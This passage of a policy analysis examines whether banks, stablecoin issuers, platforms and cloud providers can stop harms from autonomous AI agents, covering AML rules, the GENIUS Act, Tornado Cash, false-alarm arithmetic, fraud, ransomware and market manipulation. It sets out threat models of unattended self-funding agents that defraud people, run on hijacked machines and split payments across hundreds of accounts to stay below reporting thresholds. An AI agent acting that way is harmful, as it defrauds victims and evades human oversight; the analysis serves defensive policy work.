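| Digital Services Act | Knowledge, usually from a report | Remove the material promptly | An agent can post new versions faster than people report them |
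| Section 230 | Nothing, for most civil claims | Nothing | The information must come from another "person or entity", and an agent is probably neither |
| Take It Down Act | A valid request from the person shown | Remove the image and known identical copies | An agent can produce a new image that isn't an identical copy |

AML law is based on the assumption that a customer's identity helps to explain the account's activity. If software directs the payments, the bank has verified the owner but is monitoring the software's behavior. An agent doing legitimate work may buy supplies at four in the morning or make hundreds of tiny payments, which would be odd for its owner, while an agent committing fraud may make a few payments that look normal. The bank often can't tell from the traffic which customers are using software.

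The Digital Services Act handles this better in one respect, because an illegal advertisement is illegal whoever or whatever wrote it, so the site doesn't have to work out whether it is dealing with a person. But each report covers only the material it identifies. If an agent posts 50 new advertisements a day and each stays up for two days before someone reports it and the site removes it, about 100 are online at any time. Closing the account is more effective, and the act requires larger platforms to warn and then suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal material.

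Section 230 probably still protects the site, because a court would attribute the advertisement to the operator who set the agent to work. If the site's own agent had written the advertisement, the site might be partly responsible for creating it and lose the protection. A post by an unattended agent is harder to attribute, since the agent's former operator may never have intended or seen it.

Knowledge can also create liability for companies that move money. In May 2026 Missouri's attorney general sued CoinFlip, which runs cryptocurrency kiosks, for knowingly facilitating fraudulent transactions, according to Akin's *CryptoLink* (2026). The state wants up to $1,826,000 in penalties at $1,000 per violation, which works out at one violation a day for five years. That case depends on what CoinFlip knew, but a bank can break anti-money-laundering law without knowing of any particular crime,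 by failing to monitor transactions properly. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years.

### Stablecoin issuers and the GENIUS Act

American stablecoin issuers generally have anti-money-laundering duties already, as money transmitters. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 gives them their own rules. FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a proposal from the Treasury's financial crime and sanctions offices, sets out what the act requires. An issuer must identify its customers, keep records, report suspicious transactions and be able to block or freeze illegal ones. It may issue tokens only if it can seize, freeze or destroy them when a court or federal agency orders it to.

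These duties mostly concern the issuer's direct customers, and an agent is rarely one of them. Issuers deal mainly with a small number of large companies, such as exchanges, which pass the tokens on. Suppose an exchange buys $10 million of tokens from the issuer and sells $500 of them to a customer, who sends $50 to an agent's wallet. The issuer has checked the exchange, and the exchange has checked its customer, but if someone else operates the agent, neither company has checked that person.

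The proposed rules leave this gap open. Issuers would have to report suspicious activity only in the primary market, where they issue and redeem tokens (National Law Review, *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*, 2026). A second proposal, in June, would limit identity checks to direct customers. The agencies provisionally rejected as unfeasible a "global" duty to check everyone who holds the token (Sanneh, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*, 2026). In August the Treasury proposed extending liability under the act to exchanges (Sanneh, *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*, 2026). That would add a check closer to the agent, but a transfer between two private wallets doesn't involve an exchange.

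| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | The GENIUS Act becomes law |
| April 2026 | FinCEN and OFAC propose AML and sanctions duties for issuers |
| June 2026 | Agencies propose identity checks on issuers' direct customers |
| August 2026 | The Treasury proposes to extend liability to exchanges |
| 21 October 2026 | The OCC, which supervises national banks, finalises rules on licensing, reserves and redemption |
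| 18 January 2027 | Issuing a payment stablecoin without authorisation becomes illegal |
| 18 July 2028 | Exchanges and similar firms may no longer deal in non-compliant stablecoins |

The last two dates come from Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule* (2026) notes that the OCC left anti-money-laundering (AML) requirements to a separate rule. Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) still listed the AML and identity rules as proposals on 5 November. Two weeks later, the Treasury sent AML standards to the White House for final approval, according to Keely's *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK* (2026). The proposed AML rule for issuers would take effect a year after it became final, so not before late 2027.

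Even then, a company that missed one agent would seldom face a penalty. Under the April proposal, regulators would act only against a significant or systemic failure to maintain the AML programme, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies propose anti-money laundering, sanctions requirements for stablecoin issuers* (2026).

### What regulators and Congress have asked about agents

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international AML standards that countries write into their own laws. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, which grew out of a June 2025 meeting, is mainly about false identities. In one country, criminals combined stolen documents with their own details, opened bank accounts under the resulting identities and got past facial recognition. In another scheme, criminals used a video conference with fake executives to persuade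 a finance chief to transfer $25 million. So even the identity check, the part of AML law that doesn't depend on who directs the payments, is getting weaker.

The same study warns that agents could run millions of mule accounts, which pass stolen money along, according to Business Standard (2026). The law firm TLT says agents might manage complex laundering without human supervision. Both claims are forecasts, not reported cases. FATF (2026) reported in July that the use of AI in cryptocurrency crime was growing at scale, but its examples were deepfakes, false identities and recruitment scams. The full report also warns that agents may help attackers find flaws in financial programs on blockchains, according to 21 Analytics, which sells compliance software.

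US lawmakers discussed payments by AI agents at a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 2 September 2026. Circle's Heath Tarbert told them that agents need programmable payment systems that run around the clock, and members pressed the company on identity controls for software-initiated payments, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that on 16 November, financial officials on opposite sides of the world asked how institutions can remain accountable for agents they deploy and how they can know whether a customer's agent has authority to move money.

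Both problems concern an agent with a known institution or customer behind it, and the new payment protocols also serve such agents. The fake-flat operator has given his agent full authority over his own account, so confirming that authority would not help a bank detect the fraud. Digital Watch's *Financial crime risks are reshaped by the rise of autonomous AI agents* places responsibility on developers and operators, and notes that agents leave less time to detect a crime. Wu thinks existing law can deal with a company that deploys an agent, but finds no settled answer for anonymous developers whose agents run on decentralised infrastructure.

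### Tornado Cash and services that nobody controls

Both legal models need a company or person to obey them. The litigation over Tornado Cash tested what happens when there is nobody who can. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where money came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as one ether, into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later, the user gives the pool a mathematical proof that one of the deposits is theirs, without revealing which, and withdraws the money to a new address. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the pools, so nobody could alter them or switch them off.

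OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, which made it illegal for Americans to use the service. OFAC said North Korean hackers had laundered more than $455 million through it. The main website went offline and use fell sharply, but the pools kept working for anyone who could reach them another way.

Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them. The sanctions law lets the Treasury block the "property" of foreign people and organisations. The court held that the unchangeable programs weren't property, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. It left Congress to fix any gap in the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

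Prosecutors could still charge the people involved. A Dutch court convicted one developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Such convictions may deter people from building or promoting similar services, but they don't stop a program that already runs without its developers.

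The appeals court's reasoning applies only where nobody has control, and many services described as decentralised do have someone in control. FATF applies its standards to any person with control or sufficient influence over such a service. The Tribune's *FATF flags rising misuse of decentralised finance by criminals* reports FATF's finding that someone often keeps administrative privileges or the power to change the program. Of the 142 countries that reported, 132 hadn't applied the standards to these services, and only two had licensed or registered any. Programs of this kind held about $87 billion in May 2026, almost twice as much as three years earlier, according to figures cited by FATF (2026).

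When an agent pays through a program that nobody controls, no company handles the payment, so a court cannot order one to refuse it. The law can act only on companies that handle the money before or after the program does, for instance by requiring an exchange to scrutinize money that arrives from a mixing service. An unattended agent, like Tornado Cash, may have no owner to prosecute, but it still runs on a machine that somebody owns and can switch off.

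### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a company handles a million agent sessions a day, and 100 of them are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A website that blocks suspected agents also turns away real people, but harmful sessions here are so rare that nearly all the alarms are false:

harmful sessions flagged = 100 × 95% = 95

harmless sessions flagged = 999,900 × 1% = 9,999

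share of flags that are right = 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

If the company closed every flagged account, it would cut off about 105 harmless customers for each harmful one. If staff instead reviewed each flag for ten minutes, the work would take about 1,680 hours a day, or 210 people working eight-hour shifts.

A second piece of evidence may help even more than a better detector. The FATF study lists warning signs that financial intelligence units use against deepfake fraud, including rapid payments to newly opened accounts, withdrawals straight after a deposit, one device shared by supposedly separate customers, and many disputed payments. Suppose the company acts only when it also finds a second sign, which appears in 60% of harmful sessions.

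| Evidence required | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Detector and a sign present in 0.5% of the harmless sessions it flags | 57 | 50 | 53% |
| Detector and a sign present in 20% of the harmless sessions it flags | 57 | 2,000 | 2.8% |

The second sign is useful only if it is rare among the false alarms. A detector that flags hidden network addresses will flag many people who care about privacy, so a second test for some other privacy tool would flag the same people again. A victim's complaint is much better evidence because harmless sessions seldom produce one, but it usually arrives after the harm. Requiring more evidence also causes the company in the table to miss 43 harmful sessions instead of 5.

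Registration could reduce the number of harmless sessions that need screening. If 90% of those sessions came from registered agents that the company trusted, the detector alone would raise about 1,000 false alarms instead of 9,999, and about 9% of its flags would be correct. This assumes no harmful agent registers.

How accurate a flag has to be depends on what the company does with it. Asking 10,000 customers to confirm a payment on their phones is a small nuisance, and an unattended agent might be unable to answer. For most kinds of fraud, closing 10,000 accounts would cause far more harm than it prevented.

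### What AML law achieves and costs

Banks have screened for criminal money for decades, with modest results. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money in the world's financial system. Europol estimated that European Union countries confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. Both figures are old and depend on rough guesses about the total amount of criminal money. They also leave out prevention, because a fraudster who can't open an account has no money there to confiscate.

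American firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, police followed up on 4% of the median bank's reports. Investigators use more of the reports than that, because they can search them without contacting the bank. But a firm that fears a penalty for missing a crime has good reason to report anything doubtful, which makes the useful reports harder to find.

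The US Government Accountability Office studied eleven banks and found that the direct costs of AML compliance were between 0.4% and 2.4% of their operating expenses in 2018. Smaller banks tended to spend a larger share. These figures don't include the cost to customers whom a bank delays or turns away. FinCEN and OFAC report that some commenters on the stablecoin rules expected meaningful initial costs, especially for firms new to regulation, but thought clearer rules would make compliance cheaper in the long run.

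Enforcement also lags well behind legislation. The Travel Rule requires crypto firms to pass on the names of a transfer's sender and recipient. By July 2026, 83% of the countries FATF surveyed had passed laws to implement it, up from 73% a year before. But only 51 of 149 countries were "largely compliant" with FATF's crypto standards as a whole, according to CNA's *Organised crime groups move billions through crypto, global financial crime watchdog warns* (2026).

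### The case for wider duties

Supporters of wider duties can accept most of this. Their argument is about who can still act after a developer has published a model. The operator may be unreachable, but a messaging or cloud company can be found, keeps records and can cut off service. It may have little reason to act voluntarily, because the victims are usually other people. Kraakman thought this lack of incentive was one of the conditions under which a duty on gatekeepers made sense. Imposing the duty on every competitor also removes the price advantage of companies that don't check.

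Lawmakers could extend identity checks to more kinds of company, as the unfinished American proposal for cloud customers would have done. Or they could require more companies to act on well-evidenced reports, as ICANN's contracts already require of domain registrars. Identity checks work better against an unattended agent that needs a new account. Report-based duties seem better suited to an agent with an operator, because the company responds to what the agent did and doesn't have to watch everyone else.

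### Privacy, exclusion, displacement and private policing

The privacy objection affects the most people, because an identity rule collects documents from everybody to find a few offenders. Those documents can also leak. In 2025 criminals bribed support contractors for Coinbase, who copied data on more than 69,000 customers, including images of identity documents. Collecting less would partly answer the objection, though companies would then have less to give investigators later. A company could accept a proof-of-personhood credential instead of a document, and a rule could apply only to bulk messaging or large rentals. American regulators have shown some restraint. Besides rejecting the "global" duty on stablecoin issuers, FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identities for much smaller cross-border payments and to apply the requirement to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's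 *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

Strict liability for bad customers can also lead companies to exclude lawful ones. Suppose a bank earns $50 a year from a small account and sees a 1% chance that the account will bring a $10,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $100, so the bank is better off closing the account, although the customer is almost certainly honest. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document. A company that can't tell good agents from bad ones might ban them all, including one that a disabled customer relies on to fill in forms. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by allowing low-limit accounts that need fewer checks, and by punishing systemic failures instead of single mistakes, as the April stablecoin proposal would. They can't eliminate it, because any penalty large enough to change a company's behaviour also makes doubtful customers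 less attractive.

Offenders can also move to companies abroad or to services without a gatekeeper. CoinGeek's *Stablecoins* describes a FATF warning that Tether's willingness to freeze tokens could push criminals towards stablecoins without a freeze function. FATF's July report describes a financial conglomerate with criminal links that was developing its own stablecoin to resist freezing. In 2018, the US Congress removed Section 230's protection for sites that facilitate sex trafficking, and police seized the advertising site Backpage. Some of the advertising then moved to sites hosted abroad, which made it harder for American police to obtain evidence.

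A rule that pushes offenders onto another route can still work if that route is sufficiently worse. A stablecoin that few honest sellers accept is less useful to an agent than USDC. Countries can also make access to their markets depend on compliance, as the GENIUS Act does for foreign issuers whose tokens circulate among Americans. FATF says the countries with significant crypto industries account for about 97% of the market, so full enforcement in that group would leave an offender much less choice. But an agent that needs to make only one payment can put up with an inconvenient currency.

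The last objection is that these laws make companies do police work without the legal limits that apply to the police. A customer may never learn that his bank has reported him, and a company can close an account without going to court. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as abuse, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account.

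American law tries to keep some distance between the two roles. It requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find but not to search for it, partly because a court might treat a compulsory search as a government search and exclude the evidence. The Digital Services Act instead regulates the company's decision. Platforms generally have to give users reasons for removing material or suspending an account, and larger ones must offer an appeal that is not decided by software alone. Supporters can fairly add that companies already close accounts under their own terms, often with no appeal, so a legal duty with safeguards might protect users better than they are protected now. But with 9,999 harmless sessions flagged every day, companies would need a large additional staff to handle the appeals.

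## Which threats a check can reach, category by category

Most harmful activities need several resources in sequence, and a refusal at any step can stop them. A check can reach a threat if at least one essential step goes through a provider who can see the misuse and refuse. The check can prevent the harm only if that step comes before the harm occurs.

An operator needs an open route through every step of an activity, so a defender can stop him by closing all the affordable routes through any one step. Suppose an activity has three steps, and independent checks stop 30% of attempts at each. Then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, of attempts get through. If the operator can skip the second step, or finds an equally cheap supplier for it who doesn't check, the second check stops nobody and 49% get through.

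### Consumer fraud

Consumer fraud has four steps: contact, deception, payment and laundering. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts reported losses from internet crime at $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of that. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, or about 4% of the total. The true share may be higher, since victims often can't tell whether software wrote the messages.

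Cryptocurrency investment fraud was the most costly kind, at $7.2 billion. A scammer makes contact through a text message, social network, advertisement or dating app, then moves the conversation to a messaging app. The victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading site, which displays invented profits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammer demands taxes and fees, then disappears. Organised groups in Southeast Asia run most of these scams and use trafficked people as forced labour. An agent could do much of the writing these workers do, but the victim would still have to send the money.

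Companies that carry the first message can refuse an account, but verifying a replacement often costs only about ten cents. They also have less reason than banks to block fraudsters, because they don't usually bear the loss. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator promised to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use to reach victims. The fake site needs a domain name and hosting, but the rest of the deception can run on a private machine.

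Payment is the strongest place for a check because a scam victim loses the money only when the transfer goes through. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's firm and the recipient's firm split the cost. According to Payment Expert (2026), critics called the refund requirement an "expensive refund mechanism" that did nothing to stop the scams.

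Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, gives a partial answer. The value of APP scams on Britain's main instant payment system was about 21% lower in the first year of the rules than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms' extra costs, apart from refunds, were £44 million to £56 million. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%.

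That pattern fits the idea that liability made careless firms more careful. Some of it would probably have appeared anyway, because firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve. The rules also applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected firms to compare them with.

Delaying payments may have helped reduce losses. Since October 2024, British law has given banks more time to hold suspicious payments, and some firms built systems to hold risky payments and release them after a check. One such firm reported losses about 50% below its forecast, but it had also introduced new detection models, warnings and monitoring of incoming money, so the effect of the delays alone is unclear.

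Some fraudsters seem to have switched routes. Losses on payments abroad, which the refund rules don't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the rules began. If all the extra foreign losses came from displaced fraud, they would offset about half of the £73 million gain. The comparison is rough because the foreign figures are dated by when victims report scams and the domestic ones by when the scams happen.

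Refunding a victim also doesn't reduce the fraudster's income. The PSR (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money lost in cases covered by the rules, or £316 million over 18 months. But the senders' firms recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims, according to Frontier Economics. The rules prevent fraud only by giving firms a reason to stop future fraudulent payments.

American victims who report a transfer quickly can get help from the FBI. Its recovery team sends details of suitable cases to a contact at the recipient's bank and asks for a freeze, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%, according to Security Point Break (2026), a security news site. That rate covers only selected cases, and the frozen money equals about 4% of that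 year's reported fraud losses.

Victims may also resist a warning while they still trust the scammer. In 2025, the FBI contacted 3,780 people who appeared to be in the middle of a crypto investment scam, and 78% of them didn't know they were being scammed, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them more than $225 million.

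Scammers can also collect money without a bank transfer. In about 725 complaints to the FBI in 2025, they sent couriers to collect cash or precious metals. Losses came to $312 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. This method requires a person to go to the victim's door, and the victim usually has to withdraw money or buy the gold first, which gives a bank or dealer a chance to ask why.

Laundering happens after the victim has lost the money, so closing a laundering network rarely gets it back, though it may make the next fraud less profitable. Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks, according to analysis by the blockchain-tracing company Chainalysis in Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026).

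### Ransomware

Ransomware locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays. In a traditional attack, the attacker breaks in, encrypts the files, demands a ransom, receives it in cryptocurrency and converts that into ordinary money.

The security company Sophos (2026) found that half of the ransomware incidents in its annual survey started with malicious email or phishing. Email providers therefore have a chance to stop many attacks before they do harm, but attackers can instead use a stolen password or an unpatched software flaw, or buy access from someone who has already broken in. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* cites a fall in the average price of such access from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026.

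Attackers can encrypt a victim's files without using any outside service, but they increasingly skip encryption and instead copy the data and threaten to publish it. In the second quarter of 2026, fewer of the cases handled by Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, reached encryption, while attackers stole data in 76% of them. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes how members of one group, Silent Ransom, posed as IT staff and walked into law firms to steal files. A better defence against encryption would not have affected these thefts.

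To demand a ransom, the attacker needs only to leave a note on the victim's machine with a way to reply. The victim usually buys the cryptocurrency for the payment from a company, and the attacker may later cash out through an exchange. Both steps come after the attacker has locked or copied the files. The damage can be far larger than the ransom. Chainalysis cites an estimate that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused $2.5 billion in economic harm, about three times the $820 million in ransom payments it traced worldwide that year.

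The $820 million in income identified so far for 2025 is 8% below the 2024 total, but the gap may disappear. Chainalysis expects the 2025 figure to reach or pass $900 million as it identifies more payments, just as the 2024 total grew from $813 million to $892 million.

The share of victims who pay has fallen much further on Chainalysis's measure, from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The payment rate in Coveware's cases has also fallen, to 23% in the third quarter of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*, and to a new low in the second quarter of 2026, when only 15% of victims of pure data theft paid. Sophos, however, found that 48% of organisations with encrypted data paid, close to its average for the previous four years. Organisations that can't use their files may have more reason to pay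 than those that only fear a leak.

Attacks did not fall along with the payment rate. The number of victims that gangs claimed on their websites rose by 50% in 2025, but this count exaggerates the increase if gangs mainly list victims who refuse to pay. Suppose there are 100 attacks, 60 victims pay and the gangs name the other 40. If only 30 pay the next year, the gangs name 70, a rise of 75% with no additional attacks. Some gangs also list old victims again or copy names from each other. Reports from American financial firms don't rely on the gangs' lists, though they cover only incidents the firms notice. These reports recorded 1,512 incidents in 2023 and 1,476 in 2024, according to FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime office. Incidents fell by only 2% in 2024, even though police took down LockBit, one of the largest gangs, that year.

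Pressure on cash-out has therefore probably reduced income somewhat without reducing attacks much, though even the effect on income is uncertain. Chainalysis credits action against laundering networks with limiting some of the money, but also credits better incident response and closer regulatory scrutiny. Victims have reasons to refuse payment that do not depend on an exchange. In The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, outside experts said companies had learned that paying rarely ends well. The LockBit operation reinforced this lesson, because police found that the gang had kept data it had promised to delete.

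The low cost of an attack helps explain why attackers' lower income has had so little effect. Suppose an attacker spends $4,390 on access to ten organisations, at $439 each, and manages to demand a ransom from only one. If that victim has a 28% chance of paying the 2025 median of $59,556, the attacker can expect about $16,700. His income would have to fall by almost three-quarters before it failed to cover the access. This leaves out labour and laundering costs, and good access to a large company costs more. An AI agent that did the labour cheaply would make it even harder to push him into a loss.

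### The verdicts

The table applies the same rule to nine kinds of threat. "Reachable" means a provider could prevent much of the harm. "Reachable only at scale" means checks could limit large operations but would miss small ones. "Out of reach" means no outside company has a dependable chance to refuse. The verdicts describe what providers could do, whether or not the law yet requires it.

| Threat | Step that cannot be skipped | Provider who meets it | Before or after the harm | Cheapest substitute | Verdict |
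|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer fraud | The victim's payment | The victim's bank or exchange, and the recipient's bank | Before | A foreign account or cryptocurrency | Reachable |
| Ransomware | The ransom payment | The exchange that sells or cashes the cryptocurrency | After | An exchange with weak checks, or a laundering network | Reachable only afterwards |
| Espionage and sabotage | Entry into the target's systems | Often only the target itself | Before | A stolen password or another exposed machine | Out of reach |
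| Unattended self-funding agent | Computing power | The cloud company or marketplace | Before further harm | A hijacked machine | Reachable only at scale |
| Influence and harassment | A way to reach the audience or victim | The platform or mail company | Before, if it acts quickly | A bought or stolen account | Reachable only at scale |
| Sexual images of real people | Making the image | None | No check before the first harm | None needed | Out of reach when made, reachable only afterwards when shared |
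| Biological weapons | A pathogen or the DNA to make one, and laboratory work | The DNA supplier or laboratory | Before | A supplier that doesn't screen | Reachable |
| Attack with an owned machine | Use of the machine | None after the sale | No check before the harm | None needed | Out of reach |
| Market manipulation | A trade that turns the false price into profit | The broker or exchange | Usually after | A lightly regulated or decentralised crypto exchange | Reachable only afterwards |

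The pessimistic verdict on espionage still holds even though Anthropic stopped the Chinese group that used its model. Spies don't have to use a model that its provider can monitor, and the laboratory worm didn't use one.

Whether a check can reach an unattended agent depends on the agent's size, because a supplier is much more likely to notice a large fleet than a single rented server. It also depends on how the agent earns its money. If it pays its rent through fraud, its victims' banks can stop the income even if the cloud company notices nothing.

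Influence and harassment share a row because both need accounts. A persuasion campaign needs many accounts, which a platform can link to each other. A harasser may need only one, so the platform usually learns of the abuse from the victim.

Checks can work against biological weapons because a DNA supplier can refuse an order before anyone has made anything dangerous, although American law doesn't yet require suppliers to screen privately funded customers. Checks would be less effective if machines that make DNA without screening became common, because the laboratory work would then be the main remaining obstacle.

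### Market manipulation

A manipulator creates a false impression of an asset's price or of the demand for it, then trades to profit from it. In a pump-and-dump scheme, he buys shares in a little-known company, persuades others to buy them and sells as the price rises. Suppose he buys a million shares at $0.50. If his messages push the price to $2 and he sells at an average of $1.50, he makes $1 million, mostly from people who are left with nearly worthless shares.

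Fake investment clubs recruit people through social media and messaging apps and steer them towards particular shares. An agent could write the messages and pose as a crowd of enthusiastic investors. Americans reported about $160 million in losses from these clubs to the FBI in 2025, in about 1,600 complaints. The figure covers only one kind of scheme and leaves out people who never realised someone had manipulated the price.

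To profit, the manipulator needs an account with a broker or a crypto exchange. Regulated brokers identify their customers and must report suspicious trading, and stock exchanges can compare orders from many brokers. But a single purchase of a cheap share looks normal, and the pattern appears only after the price has moved and other people have bought. The broker can still freeze the proceeds, and investigators can find the account holder.

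The authorities can take a long time to act against market manipulation. Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, used software to place large orders that he intended to cancel, which made other traders misjudge demand. The exchange questioned his orders before the American market's brief crash in May 2010, which the authorities later said he had contributed to, but police did not arrest him until 2015.

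A market manipulator can use hijacked brokerage accounts to create demand for a share, but still needs another account in which to take the profit. In the first half of 2025, intruders made unauthorised trades worth more than ¥500 billion (over $3 billion) through Japanese customers' brokerage accounts. They typically sold the customers' investments and bought thinly traded shares, which raised the price of shares that they or their partners could hold in other accounts.

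Market manipulators can avoid brokers more easily in crypto markets, where anyone can create a token and trade it through a program that nobody controls. The first company to encounter them may be the exchange where they convert the proceeds, if they convert them at all.

### An attacker who wants damage and no money

If the ransomware attacker doesn't care about being paid, he doesn't need the last two steps of his chain. He still has to break in, but he loses nothing if the payment is blocked, so the threat moves from "reachable only afterwards" to "out of reach".

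In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It displayed a ransom demand and an email address for victims who had paid. The German mail company Posteo closed that address on the first day. The closure mainly stopped victims from writing to the attackers, although it was a success by the usual test, since a provider saw the misuse and refused. The software had been built to destroy data, and paying could not have restored the files. The American government, which blamed the Russian military, later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

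Market manipulation changes in the same way. In April 2013, intruders took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. American shares briefly lost about $136 billion. The intruders could cause this fall without a brokerage account and would have needed one only to profit from it.

Fraud is different because the victim's payment is itself the harm, whatever the attacker wants. A bank that holds a transfer protects the customer whether the attacker wants the money or only wants to cause damage. Whether a check can reach a threat therefore depends on whether money has to move for the victim to be hurt, and the attacker's motive matters only when the harm doesn't require a payment.

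The FBI's figures can't establish that most harm passes through a payment, even though fraud makes up a large share of reported losses. They include only $32 million in ransomware losses, mainly because they normally leave out lost business, repairs and staff time, and because some victims report no loss at all. Sabotage causes the same kinds of costs, so a count of stolen money understates its harm.

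### Many small harms below every threshold

Suppose an agent tricks 100,000 people into paying $20 each for something that doesn't exist. The agent collects $2 million, but each victim's payment is only $20. Few victims will spend an afternoon on a complaint. British payment firms may also deduct up to £100 from each refund, so a victim of a £20 scam can get nothing back, and the firm has little financial reason to stop the payment.

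Fraud already shows signs of moving this way. Frontier Economics found that the number of scam payments in Britain rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, with the increase concentrated in low-value scams. Some fraudsters also appear to have had victims make several smaller payments instead of one large one.

The recipient's bank is in a better position, because it can add the payments together. The $5,000 reporting threshold for American banks applies to the total. To stay below it, the agent could take at most 249 payments of $20 in each account, so it would need 402 accounts to collect about $2 million. If each account cost $200 to buy or rent, they would cost about $80,000 in total, or 4% of the takings. At $2,000 each, they would cost 40%. Stricter identity checks raise the price of an account, so they help against small frauds even though no single payment looks wrong.

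Complaints about an account collect at the bank that holds it. If each victim has an independent 1% chance of complaining, an account with 249 victims has a 92% chance of attracting at least one complaint. The bank can then examine the other 248 payments. By then it is too late to help those victims unless the money is still in the account, but the bank can protect later victims, and shared devices or addresses may lead it to other accounts.

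This works because the money has to come together somewhere. Many small harms never pass through one place. An agent could send one cruel message to each of 100,000 strangers, or post a single false review of each of 10,000 shops, using a different account and service each time. Each company would see one minor offence, and no bank would see anything. The companies could find the pattern only by comparing their records, which would also mean sharing information about all their other users.
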